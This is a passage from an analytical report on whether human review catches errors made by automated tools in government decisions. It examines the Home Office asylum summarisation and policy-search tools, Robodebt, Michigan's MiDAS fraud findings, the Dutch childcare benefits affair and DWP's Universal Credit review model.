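| Errors after the check | 88 | about 26 |

In A, the check reduces the error rate from 20 to 8.8 per cent. In B, it raises the rate from 2 to about 2.6 per cent, because the official corrects four errors and makes about ten new ones.

A check helps only if it removes more errors than it adds:

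pd > (1−p)f, or equivalently d/f > (1−p)/p.

In A, the right-hand side of the second form is 80/20 = 4, so the official must be at least four times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a correct one, and she is 60 times as likely. In B, she would have to be at least 49 times as likely, but she is only 20 times as likely. To break even, she would have to catch 49 per cent of the errors or cut her false overrides from 1 per cent of correct outputs to about 0.4 per cent.

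Checking makes the better tool's results worse and the poor tool's results better, but the better tool still ends up with fewer errors, 26 compared with 88. Illustration B is therefore a reason to improve the check, or to ask what other purposes it serves, rather than to go back to the poor tool.

An official who never changes anything has a catch rate of zero but makes no false overrides, so her check neither removes nor adds errors, and R equals p. The harm in B comes from an official who occasionally intervenes and is usually wrong when she does.

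The AI's error rate was 27 per cent for both the hotel reviews and the birds. Adding people raised it to 31 per cent for the reviews and lowered it to 10 per cent for the birds. An authority therefore cannot judge from a tool's error rate alone whether a human check will help.

Authorities may also find it hard to learn the tool's error rate from their officials' corrections. Naito points out that an institution sees only the errors that its reviewers detect. In 10,000 cases like those in B, the tool would make 200 errors and officials would correct 40. If the authority took those 40 for the total, it would put the error rate at 0.4 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The estimate would be even lower if officials caught fewer errors. Counting every override would not help much, because most of the overrides in B are mistakes.

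### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally, but some do much more harm. Suppose that all 20 of the tool's errors in B are wrongful refusals of asylum, and all of the official's false overrides are grants to people who do not qualify. Her check then prevents four wrongful refusals but adds about ten wrongful grants. If a wrongful refusal is more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrongful grant, the check is worthwhile even though it raises the error rate. Many people would say that the difference is far greater than that when a refusal sends a refugee back to persecution.

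An overall error rate also does not show who bears the errors. Human review could reduce the total but leave one group with a larger share of the remaining errors, for example if officials doubted favourable outputs mainly when the applicant came from a particular country.

The formula also leaves out accountability, which defenders of human involvement may consider worth a slightly higher error rate. Green would reply that an official who cannot influence the result is more likely to take the blame than to provide real accountability. Naito cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

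The formula also does not measure thoroughness. A correct decision on a badly examined case, like many of those in the Home Office's quality checks, counts as a success but could still breach the duty of careful examination.

Finally, a single catch rate can hide large differences between types of error. Suppose that 1 per cent of summaries contain a false statement and 4 per cent omit a decisive fact. An official who catches 90 per cent of the false statements but only 5 per cent of the omissions catches 22 per cent of errors overall. If the supplier then eliminates the false statements, her catch rate will drop to 5 per cent, although she is working as before. An authority that saw only the overall figure might conclude that she had become careless.

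## Evidence from asylum decisions in the United Kingdom

The Home Office has given its asylum caseworkers two AI tools. It tested both on real cases in 2024, and its specialists have since checked a small number of summaries from live use. This is unusually direct evidence about AI in asylum work, but the published results do not show how often officials notice a bad summary.

### What the two tools produce

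The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns an interview transcript into a short document. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), and the department wants the summary to help officials refamiliarise themselves with a case quickly. The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. If Mrs K.'s official doubted a sentence, the official would have to search the transcript for its source.

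The Asylum Policy Search tool works like a chatbot. An official types a question, and the tool finds and summarises relevant parts of the Home Office's country policy notes and its responses to requests for country information. The department says officials still need to open the full document.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that the country notes are already summaries, so the search tool produces summaries of summaries. For example, a long human rights report might say that police in Mrs K.'s country often visit relatives before an arrest. The country note might shorten this to one line, and the tool might omit that line. An official who opened the note would find the line but not the detail in the original report. Officials relied on these notes before they had the tool, so the loss of detail in the notes is not new.

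Both tools write new text instead of only retrieving existing passages, so they can also change the wording. An essay from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, gives the examples of "fled" becoming "left" and "hid" becoming "stayed". Such changes might leave a summary roughly accurate but would make the applicant sound less frightened. The examples illustrate a risk but do not show how often it happens.

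### The 2024 pilots

In each pilot, some officials used the tool while a comparison group worked without it.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
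| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The Home Office picked the participating units because they were available, and officials logged their own cases. Users of the summary tool reviewed transcripts 32 per cent faster than the comparison group. Officials using the search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while writing the decision.

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any official used it. They removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way.

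Users had mixed opinions of the remaining summaries. In a survey of 26 people after the first phase, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65 per cent wanted to keep using the tool. Only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information, and the survey result doesn't show whether the others wanted more or less. The Home Office also reports that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if that figure comes from this survey. The survey after the second phase received only six responses, which the Home Office left out.

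The response rate was higher for the search tool, with 39 of its 50 users answering. Of these, 79 per cent were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and 5 per cent (two people) were not. Users said that the tool gave enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, but only 54 per cent said they would continue to use it.

### Why the finding on decision quality is weak

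The Home Office also reviewed a dip sample (a small selection of finished cases) from each group. Similar shares of decisions passed with and without each tool. In the summary pilot, reviewers did not attribute any failed decision to the tool. The department concluded that the tools did not appear to make decisions better or worse.

But the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered bad. If the tool had left the police visit out of Mrs K.'s summary, a specialist who noticed would have withdrawn it, and the official would have read the transcript without a summary. Because the pilot tested only summaries that an expert had approved, it could not measure how often officials would catch the faults in the other 9 per cent. The tool's real error rate was also higher than 9 per cent if the specialists overlooked some omissions.

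The numbers were also small. The evaluation does not give the size of the dip sample, but the comparison group for the summary tool logged only 95 cases. In the Home Office's routine checks, about 6 per cent of decisions were wrong, so even a review of all 95 cases would have found only about six errors. A few more errors in the other group could easily have been due to chance.

The reviewers recorded their scores in Calibre, the quality system whose figures the inspectors later could not reconcile with the Home Office's own. Tuckett adds that an internal report in July 2025 found problems with the integrity of Calibre's data after a version change. He does not say whether these problems affected the pilots.

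A review could also miss an omission even if the scores were reliable. The immigration minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that quality checks assess whether the official considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. A decision that discussed Mrs K.'s interview at length might pass this check without mentioning page 41.

The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing eleven users of the summary tool. None thought that the summary had influenced their decisions, but an official affected by anchoring might not know it. The Home Office also stated in the evaluation that the summary could not have influenced decisions because the tool does not replace any stage of the process. It based this claim on the tool's design rather than on the pilot's results.

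The pilots revealed no obvious harm from summaries that specialists had approved, which is somewhat reassuring. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small-scale, and recommended fixing the known problems before any wider rollout and monitoring continuously at the start.

### Errors since the rollout

All asylum decision-makers had the search tool from July 2025. The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026. Earlier that month, an MP had asked about the tools' error rates and how the department had validated them. In his reply of 20 April, also headed *Asylum* (2026), Norris relied on the 2024 pilots.

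In October 2026, Open Rights Group published newer figures from a six-month investigation based on answers to parliamentary questions, two ministerial letters and six responses to freedom of information requests. The Electronic Immigration Network, a UK immigration law information service, reports the main figures in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22 per cent) failed an initial assessment. At a second stage, 30 of 56 summaries failed.

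Open Rights Group acknowledges that it is unclear exactly how the specialists decided that a summary had failed. A failure could be a wrong date or the omission of the applicant's main reason for fearing persecution. An official might quickly correct a wrong date but never discover the omission.

It is also unclear how the two stages relate. The second stage covered 56 summaries, so it cannot have been only a recheck of the 45 that failed the first. Open Rights Group divides the 30 second-stage failures by the whole sample of 203 to get 15 per cent. That would be the final failure rate if the second stage rechecked all 45 and its results replaced the earlier ones. If all 30 were summaries that had passed the first stage, 75 of the 203 (37 per cent) failed at one of the stages. If the 56 were a separate sample, more than half of that sample failed.

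The Home Office's own specialists rejected a substantial share of the live summaries they checked, and each of these rates is higher than the pilot's 9 per cent. The tool has not necessarily become worse, because the specialists may have applied a stricter standard or chosen summaries that already looked doubtful. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office has refused to explain how it tests the tools for quality.

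The group also says that specialists checked just 0.3 per cent of the summaries the tool produced between April and July. This percentage compares the sample of 203 with an estimated 70,000 cases processed in the same months. The number of cases may not match the number of summaries, and any case from before 27 April predates the tool's full rollout. The estimate also looks high, since only about 58,500 people were waiting for a first decision in October 2025, although new claims keep arriving. But even if the tool produced only 20,000 summaries, the specialists checked about 1 per cent of them.

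A small sample can still give a useful estimate of the error rate if the specialists choose it well, but it cannot protect most applicants. In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary before an official used it. Now the official is usually the only person who could notice an omission. If 22 per cent of summaries are faulty, an official who decides five claims a week receives about one faulty summary a week. Officials would have to catch about six in ten faulty summaries just to reduce the share of all summaries with uncorrected faults to 9 per cent.

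There is even less evidence about the search tool. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it with the country policy team and that officials could report errors to a dedicated inbox. By August, another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped. An inbox collects only the errors that officials notice, so it can easily miss omissions.

The tools received modest ratings when inspectors surveyed 252 decision makers in July 2025. By then, 95 had used the search tool and only six had used the summary tool. Excluding people who answered "not applicable", 72 of 138 agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, while 21 disagreed. Fifty-five agreed that the tools had made them more productive, and 38 disagreed. These answers also cover general-purpose AI tools, so they are only a rough guide to the search tool. Tuckett concluded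 that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied".

Open Rights Group also disputes the promised gain in speed. It calculates that the average monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. These figures do not show that the tools slowed officials down, because many experienced staff had left and there may have been fewer cases ready to decide. The Home Office had already cut the number of people waiting to below 50,000 by November 2025. But nothing in the figures suggests that saving 23 minutes on a transcript has sped up the system as a whole.

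### What the saved minutes replaced

Ministers answer most criticism of the tools by citing the official's role. Norris told Parliament that nobody can use the summary tool to decide a claim, and that decision-makers must "read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant" first. If Mrs K.'s official follows this rule, they will read page 41 whatever the summary omits.

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, says that the rule omits the most important check, because caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' outputs against the original sources. This is compatible with Norris's answer, since an official could read the summary and then the transcript, as the rule requires, without comparing them. She would probably notice a false date, but anchoring could still lead her to overlook the answer on page 41.

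Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove says in Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* that keeping a person in the loop still carries risks if that person decides on the basis of an inaccurate summary. Her objection assumes that some officials will break the ministers' rule against relying on the summary.

The Home Office's own time savings give some idea of whether officials can follow the rule. If 23 minutes is 32 per cent of the original time, then

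23 / 0.32 ≈ 72 minutes without the tool, and 72 − 23 = 49 minutes with it.

Suppose the average transcript has 50 pages. An official has about 86 seconds for each page without the tool and about 59 with it. If she kept to her old pace, she would reach page 34 in the 49 minutes she has with the tool, so she would not get to the police visit on page 41. She also has to read the summary in that time.

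Officials could save this time and still read the whole transcript. Many officials decide claims from people they interviewed themselves, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. They might previously have read the transcript once to remember the case and then reread parts of it while writing. The summary may replace only the rereading. Officials may also read faster when they already know the outline of the story, and some of the 72 minutes may have gone on taking notes. The comparison group was small and the times were self-reported, so the true saving could be well below 23 minutes.

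The Home Office cannot count all the time saved as a benefit while assuming that officials read exactly as they did before. Either the 72 minutes included work that did not help officials examine the case, or they now examine it less closely. It is unclear which is true, because the Home Office has published only the total time from the pilot logs, not which pages officials opened.

Officials may also save less time in live use than in the pilot, where specialists removed the faulty summaries before officials could lose time on them. An official who now finds a mistake has to look for the right passage in the transcript, and may then distrust the rest of the summary and read the whole transcript. Careful officials may therefore save little time, and less than careless ones.

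Decision makers' working conditions make careful checking less likely. In the inspectors' survey, 211 of 252 decision makers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and five said quality. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, although none of the main asylum units was meeting its quality target. An official in one of these units would probably use 23 spare minutes to start another case rather than compare a summary with a transcript.

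The 37 minutes saved by the search tool are less concerning, because looking for a passage in a long country note takes time without necessarily improving the decision. However, an official may read only the passage the tool found and miss a qualification two pages later. The requirement to open the full note would prevent this if officials read the text around the passage.

### The March 2026 legal opinion

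Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion on the two tools from three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The opinion concludes that parts of the Home Office's practice are probably unlawful. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, its firmest conclusion is that fairness requires the department to tell applicants that it is using AI and how, and to give them the outputs. The department currently does neither. The barristers think this argument is strongest for interview summaries, because the applicant knows what she said and can correct mistakes. Mrs K., for example, would probably notice quickly that her summary did not mention the police visit.

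The barristers also argue that the department may have a heightened *Tameside* duty to investigate the tools before using them on asylum claims. The department would need to examine how accurate the tools are, how they affect the quality of decisions, whether they risk discrimination, and whether it could save the same time without AI. They add that officials who rely on summaries may overlook relevant considerations or base decisions on material errors of fact.

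On data protection, the opinion notes that interviews contain sensitive information on, for example, religion, politics and sexual orientation. It also argues that the Home Office cannot show it has met its equality duty without publishing an equality impact assessment. The Home Office says it has completed assessments for both tools and that they demonstrate compliance, but outsiders cannot check this without the documents.

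The opinion is a serious argument from experienced lawyers, but it is not a judgment, and no judge has heard the Home Office's reply. A campaign group paid for the opinion and wants the department to suspend the tools. The barristers also worked from limited public information. Their claims about overlooked evidence depend on officials using the summaries in place of the transcripts, which ministers deny. An applicant would still have to show that this happened in her case and affected the outcome.

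The failures among the 203 live summaries became known after the opinion. They strengthen the *Tameside* argument in particular, since the Home Office now knows from its own specialists that many summaries fall short. The Home Office could reply that checking live summaries is a reasonable way to find out how well the tool works. That reply would be less convincing for the search tool, which it has stopped testing.

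### A country note that could not be found

The Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman who said she had survived forced child marriage, rape and years of domestic abuse. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* reports that the refusal letter cited a country policy note dated July 2021 as evidence that Morocco offered enough protection to women in her position. A judge of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals, also relied on the note when rejecting her appeal.

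On 14 July 2026, a judge in the more senior Upper Tribunal said it appeared that "no such CPIN [Home Office country policy and information note] has ever existed". He added that the letter might be the result of an AI hallucination (text that a model invented) and called this "an extremely serious failing". Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used "AI-hallucinated" evidence to deny asylum* quotes these remarks from the Guardian.

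The judge suspected AI but did not establish that it caused the error, and nothing in these accounts links the error to the policy search tool. An official may have used another program, or made the mistake without any AI. The Home Office does not allow staff to use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in asylum interviews or decisions, but inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases.

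Whatever the cause, an official and a judge both relied on a document that neither can have read. Country policy notes are public, so either could have found the problem by looking for the note. A missing answer in a 50-page transcript is much harder to find. One case is not enough to estimate how often such failures happen, but it shows that a second person may miss even a simple error.

Judges who hear appeals may soon read AI summaries too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, from April 2026, reports that immigration judges have had training in a restricted version of Copilot. They are allowed to use it to outline cases, build timelines, summarise bundles of evidence and check whether a draft decision has left out evidence or arguments. They are not allowed to use it to analyse evidence, and they remain responsible for their judgments. The check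 for omissions could help an applicant if the official who decided her case overlooked something. But if the judge's summary omits the same unusual fact as the official's, the appeal will not correct the mistake unless her lawyer raises that fact.

### Outside scrutiny

The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit of the tools. Open Rights Group has asked the department to suspend them, commission an audit and request an inspection by the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. No such inspection has taken place. Tuckett's 2026 report dealt with AI only briefly, and his inspectors finished their work before the Home Office rolled out the summary tool.

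Outsiders have had little success in getting the evidence. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO decided that the department could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots. It accepted exemptions that protect policy-making and information provided in confidence. The decision concerns access to information and does not endorse the tools.

Ireland's Department of Justice has faced similar criticism for using AI to manage applicants' immigration status. In September 2026, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned of "a real risk of harm" to vulnerable people (McNally, 2026, *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status*). The warning adds little to the British evidence on whether officials catch errors, because it is not a measurement of errors.

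Later in October 2026, the Home Office repeated that trained specialists make all asylum decisions. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian report, adds that the department regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results. A failure rate alone would not show how well officials protect applicants from faulty summaries. To measure that, the Home Office would have to count how many faulty summaries officials corrected, either by letting some reach them under controlled conditions or by tracing failed summaries to the decisions that followed.

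## Evidence from welfare and unemployment benefits

Benefits authorities have come closer to counting the errors that officials miss, but only after their systems harmed people. Michigan re-examined more than 60,000 findings of unemployment fraud and counted those made by a computer alone separately from those an investigator had also handled. Public inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands examined similar failures. These schemes dealt with money, so reviewers could often check a result against payslips or invoices.

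### Robodebt and income averaging

Many Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's income. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax office data to find people it had overpaid. The scheme, known as Robodebt, covered payments going back to 2010-11. The tax data did not show fortnightly earnings, so the department averaged each person's income over the year.

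Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on a benefit for the next 13. She correctly reports that she now earns nothing. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over the whole year:

13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight.

The program therefore credits her with A$500 in each fortnight on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rule), it will calculate an overpayment of

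0.5 × (500 − 100) × 13 = A$2,600.

In fact, she owes nothing. The tax data and the arithmetic are correct, but the calculation assumes that she earned the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later inquiry, notes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that this assumption fits students especially poorly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

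Before Robodebt, an official who found a mismatch normally asked the claimant or her employer for payslips before raising a debt. The department removed this step and left the claimant to disprove the calculation, sometimes with payslips more than five years old. If she did not reply or could not find the payslips, the department could raise a debt based on her average income.

The number of cases helps explain why the department wanted to avoid the manual work. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. If an official needed two hours to obtain and read the payslips for each notice, the work would take 40,000 hours a week, the workload of more than 1,000 full-time staff. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, raised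 against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the summary of its *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Prime Minister Albanese quoted the Commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" (*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). He also read out a passage about a "constant misrepresentation" that the scheme had not changed how officials assessed income or calculated debts (reproduced in Coade, 2023). Anyone who believed the method was unchanged had little reason to re-examine it.

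Restoring human approval would have achieved little unless officials also gathered the evidence. An official who only approved the averaged figure would have sent the woman the same bill, while one who obtained her payslips would have seen at once that she had no debt.

Johnson and Harradine (2024), of the law firm Hall & Wilcox, report that the Commission also recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms they use in automation available to independent experts. An expert who read the averaging rule could have quickly identified a fault that officials would otherwise have had to find case by case.

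### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to compare claimants' reports with information from employers. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let the program issue findings of fraud with no official involved. Associated Press (2017) reports that the law allowed penalties of 400 per cent. Fraud requires intent to deceive, so an overpayment alone does not prove it.

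Northern Express, a local newspaper, describes a claimant named Martin who had a part-time job and had to report her pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment for each week, while the employer reported what she had earned in each week. If she earned $300 one week and $100 the next, for example, she would have reported $200 for both, so the totals would match but the weekly amounts would not. The program classified her reports as fraudulent, and it took her a year and a half to clear her name.

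The agency later reviewed these findings in stages:

| Review | Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| May 2017, interim | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

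The counts for December 2016 come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), and those for May 2017 from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The final figures, which exclude 4,955 cases that people had already settled through appeals, come from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

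The 93 per cent often quoted as the system's error rate covers only the first batch. The final figure of 85 per cent is a better estimate for findings the computer made alone. If the first batch is part of the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the rest.

Some people whose fraud findings were reversed still owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversals in the final review, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The fraud accusations were still wrong, and they exposed people to heavy penalties. University of Michigan (2024) reports a $20 million settlement for people the system had falsely accused.

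Findings that an investigator had handled were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone, which is some evidence that the investigators helped. However, the agency did not refer cases at random and may have sent investigators those with stronger evidence. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out anyone the investigators had cleared.

The investigators' catch rate could therefore have been very high or zero. Suppose that 85 of every 100 cases referred to them were false accusations, as among the computer's own findings. If they kept all 15 true cases and 44 per cent of the findings that remained were wrong, they must have let through about 12 false accusations:

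12 / (12 + 15) ≈ 44%.

Investigators would have caught 73 of the 85, or about 86 per cent. But if only 44 of every 100 referred cases were false to begin with, investigators who approved everything would have produced the same result. To tell which explanation is right, the agency would have to count the cases that investigators cleared.

On either explanation, thousands of false accusations remained after a person had handled the case. The main reason, according to the interim review, was that the agency had spread claimants' wages evenly over a three-month quarter, as it had in 72 per cent of the cases the review reversed. A woman who worked only in January and claimed benefits in March would appear to have hidden wages in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging.

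Averaging wages is the same mistake as in Robodebt, over a shorter period, and it accounts for roughly a third of the staff-handled findings in the interim review. An investigator who followed the agency's practice would have considered the averaged wages good evidence. To correct the mistake, she needed a weekly breakdown from the employer, which the agency said was often difficult to get.

Another 15 per cent of the interim reversals came after the agency reached a claimant and learned something new. In 5 per cent there had been no overpayment, so the agency could not have supported a finding of fraud. An official could have discovered this from the agency's own calculation alone.

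The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a new state law required human verification. According to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), trained staff now investigate every case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. In 2021, a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that he still received daily calls about similar problems. His account gives no error rate, and people whose cases went well would not have called him, but it is a reason to check whether the required review works.

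### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and later checked whether they had qualified for it. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and sent those with high scores to officials for a manual check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of the score. An official would know that an application had a high risk score, but not whether the reason was the family's income, the childcare hours or something irrelevant.

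One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority. An official who did not know why the model had selected a parent could not tell that nationality had contributed. She could still examine the parent's invoices, but the selection gave her reason to be suspicious of them.

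The rules then turned small problems into very large debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance. Suppose she received €10,000 and had to contribute €1,000, but could prove only €900. A proportionate rule might reclaim a tenth of the allowance, but under the authority's reading of the law, she had to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this reading until October 2019.

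A careful official could therefore establish every fact correctly and still ruin the family. Better software, such as a model that did not use nationality, would have distributed the checks more fairly, but any parent it selected would still have faced the same rule.

Some families suffered without being selected by the model. Fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to groups of parents who used them, including parents who had done nothing wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such investigation. Officials had suspected these parents as a group, which is a failure of careful examination with or without a model.

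A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. Accounts that blame only an algorithm are incomplete, because people in these institutions could have stopped the harm.

### The 2026 Universal Credit trial

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model with a narrower task. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the model helps choose which existing claims staff should re-examine. It does not calculate a debt or decide whether anyone committed fraud. The reviews are part of Targeted Case Review, a programme that began in 2022.

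The department has a strong reason to look for incorrect payments. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments at £6.7 billion in 2025-26, or 8.5 per cent of spending on the benefit, down from 9.7 per cent a year earlier. The department says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion. It also says its staff will always make the decisions. It wants to keep some of the model's criteria secret because fraudsters could use them to avoid selection. Its most senior official, Dame Sarah Healey, has said the department will consider alternatives if the model performs badly.

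The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that studies public administration, objects that only 21 per cent of reviews find payment errors. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives the same rate, with 243,600 incorrect claims in 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. The errors include underpayments, so a review sometimes helps the claimant, but more than 900,000 reviews found nothing wrong.

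These reviews took place before the 2026 trial, so the 21 per cent is a baseline the new model should beat, not its success rate. If a better model raised the share to 40 per cent, the department could find 210,000 incorrect claims with 525,000 reviews instead of a million, and would trouble far fewer people whose claims were correct. This is probably the best argument for the trial for claimants.

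The department's earlier methods of selecting claims for review were not clearly better than random selection. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, compared with 24 per cent in a random sample. The department replies that the random sample counts errors as small as 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. This is a fair point, but the department would need to compare errors of the same size to show that its targeting works.

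A needless review harms a claimant less than a false debt does, but it can still be hard on them. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports, citing the Lab, that people have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes from years earlier, and may lose the benefit if they fail. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and raised significant questions about whether the process can remain fair. The sample is too small to show how common bad experiences are.

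Reviewers seem to have more time than many asylum officials. Staffing grew from about 3,100 in April 2024 towards a target of 5,930 in March 2025, and the programme completed 923,630 reviews in that year. If it had 4,500 reviewers on average, each completed about one review per working day. That should be enough time to check bank statements and tenancy agreements properly, although reviewers must spend some of it on administration and waiting for documents.

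Many of the reviewers work for a contractor, TP, which had about 2,600 full-time equivalent agents on the programme in January 2025. The department has promised that its own staff will make the decisions, but that promise does not cover who gathers the evidence. If a contractor's agent fails to ask why a claimant's income rose in June, the official deciding the case may never learn that the extra money was a gift.

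### What reviewers cannot see in a selected case

Unfair selection is hard to see one case at a time, like the biased advice in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, and 20 per cent of claims in each group are incorrect. The model selects 400 claimants from group A and 200 from group B for review, for reasons unrelated to errors. Reviewers who make no mistakes will find 80 incorrect claims in A and 40 in B.

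Every decision is right, but 320 people in group A went through a needless review, compared with 160 in group B. Someone who looked only at the number of errors found might also conclude that group A makes twice as many. If the department trained its next model on those numbers without correcting for how many people it had reviewed in each group, the model could again select group A for review more often.

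The department already has some evidence of uneven selection by another model, which flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. The National Audit Office reports that this model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk in 2024-25, but referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024 that had also found disparities by disability and marital status. The department judged it reasonable to keep using the model.

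Officials do make the decisions there, and DWP told MPs that they had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years after reviewing them. That figure does not show how many people the officials cleared, or how many requests they rejected wrongly. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The IMA's decision is mildly reassuring, but it does not remove the disparities DWP itself found.

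### Tool, rule or check

To separate the causes, one can ask what would have happened if only one part of each scheme had been better.

| Scheme | A more accurate tool | A better rule | A thorough check of each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No help while it applied the same average | Would have prevented the false debts | Would have caught them if officials obtained payslips |
| Michigan, computer alone | Could not establish intent from wage records | Would have removed the findings based on averaging | Would have caught many false accusations |
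| Michigan, with an investigator | Would have sent fewer false flags | Would have prevented most of the errors in the interim review | Needed weekly wages, not just an official |
| Dutch allowances | Would have selected parents more fairly | Would have prevented the disproportionate debts | Could not cure the harsh rule |

Robodebt was mainly a failure of the rule, and the department made it worse by removing the evidence-gathering that would have exposed it. In Michigan's computer-only cases, the missing check caused more of the harm. A wage mismatch may be a good reason to question a claimant, but nobody did so before accusing her of fraud. The cases handled by investigators are harder to classify. Some checks may have been nominal, but even a conscientious investigator would have reached the wrong result if she accepted the agency's averaging.

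The discriminatory selection of Dutch parents was a failure of the tool, and the people who chose its inputs were responsible for it. Automation bias may have made officials more suspicious of the parents whose cases they received, but it cannot explain the size of the debts. The debts were large because the law, as the courts then read it, let the authority reclaim a whole year's allowance over a small shortfall.

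Officials can apply a bad rule on a large scale without a model. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that flawed guidance led the DWP to wrongly record 26,000 carers as overpaid carer's allowance and to pursue some of them for debt. The guidance dated from 2015 and concerned fluctuating earnings, according to Beyond the Vote's *DWP's Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2026). Fluctuating earnings also made the averaging in Australia and Michigan inaccurate. The department expects to review 200,000 cases over about two years to find everyone affected.

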